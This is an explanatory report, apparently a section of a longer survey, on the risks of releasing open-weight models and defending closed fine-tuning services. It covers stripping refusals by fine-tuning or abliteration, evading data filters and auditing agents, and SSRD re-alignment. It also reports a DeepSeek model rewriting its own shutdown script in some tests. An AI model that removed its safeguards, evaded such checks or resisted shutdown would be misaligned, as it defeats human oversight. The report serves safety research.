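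The worst case also depends on who is attacking. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test. A test in which a novice has one weekend with the model is poor evidence of what a state laboratory could do with it in two years.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper test that any developer can run. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Ideally the team would have measured this with realistic dangerous requests and expert answers, but they knew of no such collection, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They estimate it instead as

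D(θ) = accuracy(θ) × compliance(θ),

safety gap = D(θ_stripped) − D(θ_original).

Compliance is the percentage of 1,111 open-ended questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks to which the model gives an answer instead of refusing. Accuracy is its score on the multiple-choice WMDP questions. The toolkit counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so accuracy reflects the model's knowledge even if it would otherwise refuse.

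Suppose a model gets 70% of the WMDP questions right and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests. Its score is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If an attack raises compliance to 95% without changing accuracy, the score becomes 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the safety gap is 0.665 − 0.035 = 0.63.

The team studied Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights. They removed safeguards either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by abliteration, which did less damage to the quality of ordinary answers. The safety gap widened as the models grew. The formula suggests this is because larger models know more, but refusal training keeps that knowledge from raising a model's score until the safeguards are removed.

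The estimate is crude because a model that complies with every request and guesses at random would still score 0.25, and because WMDP is only a proxy for the ability to guide someone through a real attack.

A small gap doesn't make a model safe to publish either, because a model that never refuses has almost no gap, however dangerous it is. The stripped model's score matters more for the release decision. The gap shows how much danger an ordinary safety test would have missed.

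### How many developers publish such tests?

Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that, as of mid-2025, leading open-weight developers tested their models thoroughly after removing the safeguards. Meta reported assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a brief evaluation of Qwen2.5, apparently with its safeguards intact, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. When OpenAI published its worst-case test of gpt-oss in August 2025, none of these three companies had published one.

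There seems to be no newer count, but some Chinese developers now disclose more. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model. Concordia AI published the results on 25 November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports, apparently from the same evaluation, that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Testing only the hosted version would therefore have shown the lower figure.

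### Kimi K3.1 Pro needed no attack

On 8 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed, restricted-access model from June, on three new cyber ranges. These are simulated corporate networks in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack by itself.

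Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. This difference is too small to rank them. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version of this network, which Mythos 5 nearly completed. Neither model completed the hardest range, which two newer OpenAI models had. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

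Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks, so AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify it. Yet *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Perhaps the range tasks looked like the work of a professional security tester, whom the model is supposed to help. Whatever the reason, a developer who had measured only refusals would have badly underestimated what this model would do.

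Moonshot tried to limit the danger by cutting hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's unusually frank account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). AISI's results show that the model could still complete whole attacks, though it might have done better without these measures.

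Writing a new exploit is also a different skill from working through a network. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the US and British governments found that the earlier Kimi K3 was weak at writing exploits. On one test, it never achieved the most serious outcome in 41 attempts, while the leading models averaged 20 of 41. The range results don't show whether K3.1 Pro has caught up with the leading models. AISI's simulated networks also had no human defenders, and AISI cautions that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

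### The case for publishing

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model in ways that closed providers seldom allow. They can look for biases and flaws, check the developer's claims and attack the model with the tools a real adversary would use. Some research on how models work is impossible without the weights. Gong et al., Hossain et al. and Cao et al. all depended on published weights for their experiments on how safety alignment fails, so researchers would know much less about this problem if all models were closed.

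Tse and colleagues list further benefits. A hospital or ministry can run the model on its own machines, so sensitive data stays on site. Communities can adapt it to languages and professions that the large companies neglect. Security teams can use it to find flaws in their own systems without depending on a provider.

That independence matters when access depends on politics. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. A foreign company that has downloaded a model can't lose it this way.

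These benefits are harder to value. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy. They instead cite measures of popularity, such as the nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost double the year before. This shows that many people want open tools, but not how much worse off they would be with a closed service or an older open model.

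### The case against publishing

A developer can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, so publishing a dangerous model is a permanent mistake. If it waits and the model turns out to be harmless, the public loses some months of use, but the developer can still publish the weights later. When tests can't establish that a model is safe, this difference is a strong reason to wait.

The developer may also never learn that it made a mistake. It can't see how people use the weights, so a lack of reported harm is weak evidence that the release was safe. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that widespread catastrophic misuse has not occurred, but argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be dangerous because models' abilities are advancing so quickly.

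Wider access helps both attackers and defenders, but perhaps not equally. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to protect against all of them, and that defenders can't yet rely on AI tools in the systems that most need protecting. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

### Risk added to what is already available

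Both sides can accept that what matters is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. A model that helps criminals no more than the open models released last year adds little risk, even if it is dangerous in absolute terms. OpenAI tested for marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with other open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case because no earlier open-weight model had reached its level on AISI's ranges.

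Whether an open release looks harmful depends on which existing models the developer compares it with. A closed provider can monitor use, block dangerous requests and ban customers, so the same ability is less useful to a criminal in a closed model than in an open one running on a private machine. A developer who counts closed models as "already available" overlooks this difference, and almost any open release then looks harmless.

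Someone may also argue that another developer would soon publish a similar model anyway. AISI's measurements partly support this. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in offensive cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For example, it found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as the strongest closed models released four months earlier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

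Yet defenders can use those months to fix weaknesses and prepare for attacks they know are coming. And if every developer assumes that somebody else will publish, the assumption becomes self-fulfilling.

Small increases in risk also accumulate. If a rule allows each new release to be 5% more dangerous than the strongest open model before it, ten releases can raise the danger by 63%, even though no single increase looks significant. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

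### Release rules

Tse and colleagues' framework of November 2026 sets such limits through "red lines", outcomes that are never acceptable, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. To judge how close a model is to a red line, developers consider four things:

- where and how people will run the model;
- who might misuse it;
- which abilities it would give them;
- how well society could withstand the harm.

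Under the framework, a developer should be more cautious with open weights than with an equally capable closed service, because a closed provider's safeguards can reduce the risk. The developer should therefore begin closer evaluation of an open model at a lower level of ability.

DeepSeek adopted similar ideas as company policy and published a 12-page summary on 3 December 2026. The policy reaffirms its commitment to open weights but requires separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing it. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, mass manipulation, and loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

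DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk, so a model with average overall scores can still face the strictest rules in one area. ChinaTechNews and the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*) describe the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the standard safety assessment |
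| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

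The L1 rule tests marginal risk, and its weakness is that the baseline rises whenever a more capable open model is released. Under these rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have been L2 for cyberattacks, since it was ahead of other open models but behind OpenAI's newest model. Now that its weights are public, a DeepSeek model only slightly weaker at hacking would count as L1 and avoid the red-line analysis.

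Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that surround its hosted service. This is better than testing the hosted version, but it shows only how the model behaves before anyone modifies it. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and tried to increase its harmful abilities. Attackers need so little to remove refusals that DeepSeek would have to do the same to find out how harmful its models could become.

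Outsiders will find it hard to check DeepSeek's decisions. The company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that it has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own management and teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek promises to keep the people who evaluate models independent of those who release them, and to state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it published. But 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the policy summary had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. The policy's status is therefore uncertain.

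One company's restraint also has limited effect because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, another developer can freely publish a model that the first would consider too dangerous. They propose a common system of tiers in which the developer has to demonstrate a model's safety before opening it further.

### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages, for example first to selected testers, then through a hosted service, and finally as public weights. While the model runs only on its own servers, the developer has the same powers as a closed provider. It can see which harmful requests get through and learn what people achieve when they connect the model to other tools. Outside testers can also check the developer's claims before the decision to publish becomes final.

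A hosted period reveals much less about misalignment attacks, because customers can't change the weights. Someone planning serious misuse also has reason to wait for the download, since questions to a hosted service leave a record. A few weeks without incident are therefore weak evidence that publication is safe. The developer can learn more by letting vetted testers fine-tune the model under supervision, and can use their findings to improve its own worst-case tests.

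The developer also has to host the model long enough for test results to influence the decision to publish the weights. Maier reports that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its apps and API in late October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. That left less than two weeks for testing. Struppek and colleagues published their tests of the model's safeguards on 9 November. AISI published its cyber results on 8 December, by which time Moonshot could no longer withdraw the weights.

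## Can the provider of a closed model block malicious fine-tuning data?

The provider of a closed model can inspect a customer's training data, control the training and test the result before anyone uses it. These measures stop some attacks, but careful attackers get through. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) trained eight harmful models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight evaded the company's defences. A provider can still stop serving a harmful model once it finds one, or stop offering fine-tuning altogether, as OpenAI is now doing.

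### The checkpoints on a fine-tuning job

Li and colleagues found in their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security that a defence at one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks at another, so a provider needs several checks.

Before accepting any data, the provider can check who the customer is, which makes it harder for someone whose account it has closed to return under another name. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes no such check. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but doesn't require, that businesses attach an identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole business.

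The provider can then screen the data. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud and automatically scans each training file. As of March 2025, it stopped the job if the scan found harmful content above a set severity, and told the customer which categories, such as violence or self-harm, had caused the failure. OpenAI evidently screens files too, since a customer complains in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the service rejected a harmless file as unsafe without explaining why.

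The provider also decides how much of the training the customer controls. OpenAI's guide lists only three models for supervised fine-tuning, all from the GPT-4.1 family released in April 2025. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* states that this method, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers, was available only for o4-mini. OpenAI also requires at least ten examples per job, but an attack may need no more than ten.

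The training method can matter more. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a low-rank method like LoRA, which the company chose for speed and cost. LoRA was among the most effective attack methods in Gong and colleagues' tests. Ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama by 89 percentage points with LoRA, but by only 13 with prompt-tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of numbers placed before each prompt. However, prompt-tuning's results varied widely between runs, and a hundred examples raised the rate by 45 points. With the ten examples, prompt-tuning also lowered Llama's utility by 7 points, compared with 1 point for LoRA, so honest customers would get a less useful model in exchange for the extra protection.

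During training, the provider can mix its own safety examples, such as refusals of harmful requests, into the customer's data. Egler and colleagues list this as a known defence, but OpenAI's guide doesn't describe it. Instead, OpenAI suggests that customers whose models fail its safety tests consult its published rules for model behaviour for ideas for more training data.

Both companies have documented tests of the finished model. OpenAI tests each model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in any category fail, it blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Microsoft also tests for harmful answers before it lets a customer deploy the model. The results can be unpredictable. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that one model passed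 OpenAI's tests but a later model, trained on the same dataset with the same settings, failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to fix the problem.

Once the model is in use, the provider can monitor it. OpenAI said in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI also sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if it continues, usually after seven days. OpenAI doesn't offer supervised fine-tuning for these models, so this procedure may not cover fine-tuned models.

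### How well filters recognise harmful text

Gong and colleagues compared four filters that a provider could use to screen data: OpenAI's Moderation API, Meta's LlamaGuard and LlamaGuard-3, and a small classifier called GPTFuzz. They tested each filter on online comments of the kind found in pre-training data, on users' requests, and on models' responses. The sets of requests and responses each had 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe samples, and the set of comments was larger.

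The filters typically recognised more than 90% of the safe text, but their accuracy on unsafe text varied widely. The Moderation API did well on pre-training text but much worse on requests and responses. GPTFuzz did well only on responses, and the two versions of LlamaGuard did poorly on all three types of text. The unsafe pre-training samples came from collections of hateful and toxic comments, so the Moderation API's good result on them doesn't show that it could find dangerous technical knowledge.

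A fine-tuning example usually consists of a request and a response. None of the four filters was good at recognising harmful requests, but GPTFuzz could still catch many harmful examples by their responses. It was also the fastest filter, and the Moderation API was the slowest.

The team then fine-tuned the three main models on harmful examples that both the Moderation API and LlamaGuard had missed, using ten examples at a time. The table compares the resulting attack success rates with those for ten unscreened examples.

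| Model | Original | Dataset 1, unscreened | Dataset 1, missed by both filters | Dataset 2, unscreened | Dataset 2, missed by both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.0% | 90.7% | 65.3% | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Beaver-7B | 40.0% | 78.7% | 74.0% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64.0% | 88.7% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

The missed examples raised Llama's rate by 63 points with the first dataset and 21 with the second. Screening made a clear difference only for Llama with the first dataset, where the rate was 25 points lower than without screening. With the second dataset, the missed examples raised Llama's rate more than the unscreened ones did, probably because the effect of ten examples depends so much on which ten they are.

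This test may somewhat understate how well filtering can work. The researchers left GPTFuzz, the best of the four at recognising harmful responses, out of the combination, and including it might have reduced the number of missed examples. They also only simulated a fine-tuning service, so the figures don't measure how well a live one would resist malicious data.

### Why a filter that catches 95% may not be enough

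Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful examples and the provider deletes whatever it flags. If a customer uploads *n* harmful examples, the number that reach the model is on average

n × (1 − 0.95).

A filter that caught 95% of harmful examples would let through 50 of 1,000, so an attacker could get ten through by submitting 200. Even a filter that caught 99% would let through ten of 1,000.

The provider does much better if it rejects the whole job when the filter flags any example. If the filter missed each harmful example independently with a probability of 5%, a file of ten would pass with a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But misses aren't independent, because a filter that misses one example will probably miss others like it. Every example in Gong and colleagues' last test had passed two filters, so rejecting jobs over a single flag from either filter would not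 have stopped those files. A 95% catch rate on a varied collection is therefore a poor predictor of how many examples the filter will catch in a file made up of the kinds it misses.

Rejecting every job that contains a flagged example would also shut out most honest customers. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples, a harmless file of 1,000 examples has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing without a flag. Real filters can have much higher error rates on particular datasets. Egler and colleagues ran HelpSteer, a public dataset for training helpful assistants, through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 10.75% of it, including a passage that discussed the fear of death. A provider therefore has to tolerate some flags or count only severe ones, and either choice could let harmful examples through.

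Attackers can also hide harmful intent from any screening that judges examples one at a time. To find it, a provider has to examine the dataset as a whole and what the model learned from it.

### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job before the customer can use the result. Egler and colleagues ran theirs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and gave it access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The agent could read individual examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question both models and compare their answers. It could also run code and a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It chose which tools to use and in what order, then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider would block or review every job above a chosen score.

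Access to both the data and the model matters because many of the attacked models looked fairly safe when the researchers simply gave them the harmful requests. An agent that has read the data can work out what the training was meant to achieve and tailor its questions to that goal.

The team had the agent audit each of the eight harmful and five harmless models 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised the alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in either 1% or none of the audits of harmless models.

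| What the agent could use | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at zero false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% | 0% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 0.6% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| Training data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 6.2% |
| Ten agents and a lead agent, with training data and questions | 50.7% | 49.4% |

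The agent with all the tools did best at 1% false alarms, where it detected 56.2% of attacks and caught all eight types at least some of the time. But with 100 audits of harmless models, 1% is a single false alarm, and allowing none cut detection to 6.2%. On this evidence, the group of ten agents is a safer choice. Its lead agent reads the other agents' conclusions, investigates further and gives the final score, so the result depends less on one agent's mistake.

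The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. One alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of around 5%, and those audits covered only five models, while a real provider receives a much wider variety of jobs. Some of the high scores for harmless models were arguably correct. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, because harmless fine-tuning can also erode refusals. Such an alarm helps a provider catch accidental damage, but the provider would be wrong to treat the customer as an attacker.

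An audit with only the training data and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the average $120 that the team paid OpenAI to train each model. The group approach needs ten such audits plus the lead agent's work, so it would cost more than $10. That is affordable for a $120 fine-tuning job but expensive for one that costs the customer less than a dollar.

A newer model might make a better auditor than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025. In the same tests with training data and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of harmful audits at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet. The team tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

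### What the rates mean when few jobs are malicious

Most fine-tuning customers are honest, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. The probability that a flagged job is malicious is

P(malicious | flagged) = d·m / (d·m + f·(1 − m)),

where *m* is the share of all jobs that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table applies Egler and colleagues' 56.2% and 1% to 100,000 jobs. This is a realistic number for a large provider: according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), customers had already trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024. The shares of malicious jobs are only illustrations.

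| Share of jobs that are malicious | Malicious jobs | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Chance that a flagged job is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,620 | 4,380 | 900 | 86% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 562 | 438 | 990 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 56 | 44 | 999 | 5% |

If one job in a thousand is malicious, about 19 of every 20 flagged jobs are harmless. Out of 100,000 jobs, a provider that automatically blocked every flagged one would reject roughly 1,000 harmless jobs to stop 56 attacks. The flags would still help decide which jobs people should review. Reviewers would examine about 1,055 jobs instead of all 100,000, and a flagged job would be about 50 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random.

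The 44 missed jobs are harder to deal with, and an attacker whose job is blocked can try again. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of evading the audit, an attacker would have an 82% chance of evading it at least once in three attempts. An attacker who repeats the same method would probably do worse, because some attacks are much easier to detect than others. Closing the account after the first detection would also help if the attacker couldn't open another one. Preventing that is the strongest reason for a provider to verify identities.

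Together, screening and auditing could catch more than 56.2% of attacks. Egler and colleagues chose attacks that ordinary content screening doesn't detect, so that figure is the share an audit catches after screening has failed. Screening would often stop clumsier attackers, who upload plainly harmful text.

### Is a fine-tuning service as risky as open weights?

Some researchers argue that offering fine-tuning removes much of the safety advantage of keeping a model closed. In 2023, Qi and colleagues at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, at a cost of $0.20. The open-weight Llama-2-Chat lost its safeguards with similar cost and effort.

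*Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that a closed model with a fine-tuning service has a risk profile "closer to that of an open-source model". Stanford HAI repeated the argument in a January 2024 policy brief. The institute wants policymakers to look at how a company makes a model available instead of simply classing it as open or closed.

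The argument has held up well on whether an attack can succeed. Two years later, Egler and colleagues still got eight harmful models past OpenAI's defences, most of them based on the much newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The checks had made attacks harder, since plainly harmful files no longer passed so easily, but had not prevented them.

The comparison is weaker after a successful attack, because the harmful model usually stays on the provider's machines, where the provider can delete it. Microsoft, for example, doesn't let customers download models they fine-tune for one of its hosted services.

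OpenAI scheduled all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed model in the 2023 study, to shut down on 23 October 2026. This would include any harmful versions it had never detected. But anyone who removed the safeguards from Llama-2-Chat, the study's open-weight model, in 2023 can still run their copy.

How much this difference matters depends on the harm. Withdrawing a model can't take back the answers it has already given, so a service offers little more protection than open weights against someone who needs one set of dangerous instructions and gets it on the first day. The provider's control helps much more against someone who needs the model for months, for example to write fraudulent messages at scale, because the provider has another chance to detect the misuse with every request.

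The models a provider offers for fine-tuning also limit what an attacker can gain. According to its guide, OpenAI offers fine-tuning only for models from April 2025. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a criminal who wants a hacking assistant would probably do better with a recent open-weight model. This would change if a provider offered fine-tuning on its strongest models.

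### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in three steps (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

OpenAI's stated reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning concern usefulness and cost, and do not include misuse. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. OpenAI added that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?*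 gives the same wording.

The decision will stop new attacks through this platform, but harmful models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI detects them or retires the models they are based on. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. If that date holds, a model based on either one and trained on the last permitted day would run for about a week.

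OpenAI planned this wind-down to take eight months. It normally promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it makes an exception for safety and compliance, so it could act faster in an emergency.

Other companies still offered fine-tuning of closed models in 2026. Sawers reported in May that business customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. In February, Microsoft announced on a company blog that it was extending fine-tuning of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for existing customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Microsoft had said in 2025 that it would keep customers' fine-tuned models running after it retired the base models. A developer that lets another company host its model therefore needs that company's cooperation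 to withdraw the model completely.

Sawers points out that customers who still need fine-tuning can also use open-weight models. If they train these on their own machines, no provider screens their data or tests the result.

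## Can a misaligned model be re-aligned?

A provider that finds a harmful fine-tuned model on its servers can delete it or repair it through re-alignment, which is meant to restore the model's refusals while keeping what the customer wanted it to learn. Re-alignment works well on models that refused reliably before the damage, sometimes with only ten to fifty examples, but badly on models that never refused much. A repaired model can also keep damage that plain questions don't reveal.

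### What the defender needs

A defender can re-align a model only if they control the damaged copy, and the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't. A company that hosts downloaded models could still repair them before offering them to customers.

Ordinary supervised re-alignment fine-tunes the damaged model on harmful requests paired with safe answers. It works without the original model, but somebody has to write or collect the answers. Other methods use the original model as a reference for how the damaged model should respond. A provider always has the original, because every customer's fine-tuned version started from it.

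Someone without the original model may be able to build a substitute from the damaged one. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that removing the neurons responsible for R1's reasoning restored its safe behaviour. The method then trains the full model to match this cut-down copy's internal states on harmful prompts.

### How SSRD works

Gong and colleagues devised Self-supervised Representation Defense (SSRD), which uses the original model as a reference. It aims to make the damaged model treat harmful requests the way the original did.

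As a model reads a request, every layer produces a hidden state for each token. The final layer's state at the last token matters most for refusal, because the model uses it to choose the first token of its answer:

p(first token | x) = softmax(U · e(x)).

Here x is the request, e(x) is that hidden state, U is the output layer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If a harmful request produces the same e(x) in both models, and fine-tuning has left U alone, both models give the same probability to every possible opening. For a well-aligned original, the likely opening is the start of a refusal. SSRD therefore tries to make the two states match:

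1. The provider puts harmful requests to the original model and records the state e_o,i for each request i.
2. It puts the same requests to the damaged model, which produces the states e_i.
3. It trains the damaged model with LoRA to bring each e_i closer to e_o,i.

The training minimises the average distance over n requests:

L_SSRD = (1/n) Σ_i d(e_i, e_o,i), where d(e, e_o) = Σ_k |e_k − e_o,k|.

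The distance d is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. If each state had only two numbers, and the original model's state was (−2, 1) and the damaged model's was (1, 3), the distance would be 3 + 2 = 5.

The original model supplies the targets for SSRD, so the provider doesn't need written answers or have to collect harmful text. Gong and colleagues used only 50 requests, chosen from those the original model recognised as harmful. Each request provides a lot of information because a hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so 50 requests give 204,800 target values.

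A small set can also be enough because the damaged model has little to relearn. Cao and colleagues' probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after harmless fine-tuning had eroded refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tests this more directly, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had lost its refusals after training on 100 harmless examples. Replacing its final-layer state at the start of the answer with the aligned model's restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. SSRD trains a model to produce such a state itself.

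### SSRD against ordinary re-alignment

Gong and colleagues compared SSRD, using 50 requests, with supervised re-alignment, using 1,000 requests and safe answers. They repaired models that they had fine-tuned on either 10 or 100 harmful examples, with LoRA or by updating all the weights. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Attack | Original | After the attack | After ordinary re-alignment | After SSRD |
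|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | LoRA, 10 examples | 2% | 90% | 64% | 0% |
| Llama | LoRA, 100 examples | 2% | 86% | 66% | 26% |
| Llama | All weights, 10 examples | 2% | 42% | 67% | 1% |
| Llama | All weights, 100 examples | 2% | 86% | 64% | 6% |
| Beaver | LoRA, 10 examples | 40% | 80% | 55% | 21% |
| Beaver | LoRA, 100 examples | 40% | 90% | 40% | 39% |
| Mistral | LoRA, 10 examples | 64% | 80% | 77% | 81% |
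| Mistral | LoRA, 100 examples | 64% | 92% | 78% | 83% |

SSRD restored Llama to its original level of safety, or close to it, in three of the four cases. The exception was LoRA training on 100 examples, after which the repaired model still answered about 13 of the 50 test questions harmfully. In most cases, Beaver became safer than it was before the attack, perhaps because SSRD copied its behaviour on requests it had recognised as harmful and the effect spread to other requests.

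SSRD failed on Mistral. It has the damaged model copy the original's hidden states, but the original Mistral already answered most of the test questions harmfully, so there were few refusals to copy. Ordinary re-alignment did slightly better because the answers it trains on come from outside the model, but it also left Mistral more harmful than the original. A provider that relies on SSRD must first align the original model well.

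The method also worked on newer and larger models. It lowered the attack success rate from 86% to 6% in Llama-3-8B and from 90% to 5% in Llama-2-13B. In Qwen-2-7B, the rate fell from 82% to 27%, just below its original 30%.

The repair reduced utility somewhat. After the ten-example LoRA attack, Llama's utility was 0.9 points below the original's. SSRD lowered it to 2.9 points below, and ordinary re-alignment to 5.2. In the case where SSRD left 26% of answers harmful, utility also fell to 6 points below the original's. The utility tests would barely detect whether a model had started refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects. A provider should test for that separately, because a model that refuses everything also has an attack success rate of 0%.

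### When ordinary re-alignment makes a model worse

Gong and colleagues also repaired models that they had trained on 1,000 harmless maths problems, as an honest customer might. Maths training that updated all the weights raised Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, from 23% to 29% and left its attack success rate at 10%. Ordinary re-alignment then cut the maths score to 9% and raised the attack success rate to 61%. SSRD returned the attack success rate to 2% and kept the maths score at 28%.

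Ordinary re-alignment also raised Beaver's attack success rate, from 48% to 63%. Mistral's rate fell from 90% to 76%, but its maths score also fell, from 49% to 23%. SSRD preserved Mistral's maths ability but left its attack success rate at 83%. On a version of Mistral trained with LoRA, SSRD raised the rate from 80% to 86%.

Ordinary re-alignment left Llama at between 61% and 67% in every test, whether the model had started at 10%, 42% or 90%, so the re-alignment data must have mattered more than the earlier damage. The answers in that data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels answers as safe or unsafe, and a safe answer need not be a refusal. A model trained on many inoffensive replies to harmful-sounding requests may learn to reply to such requests in general.

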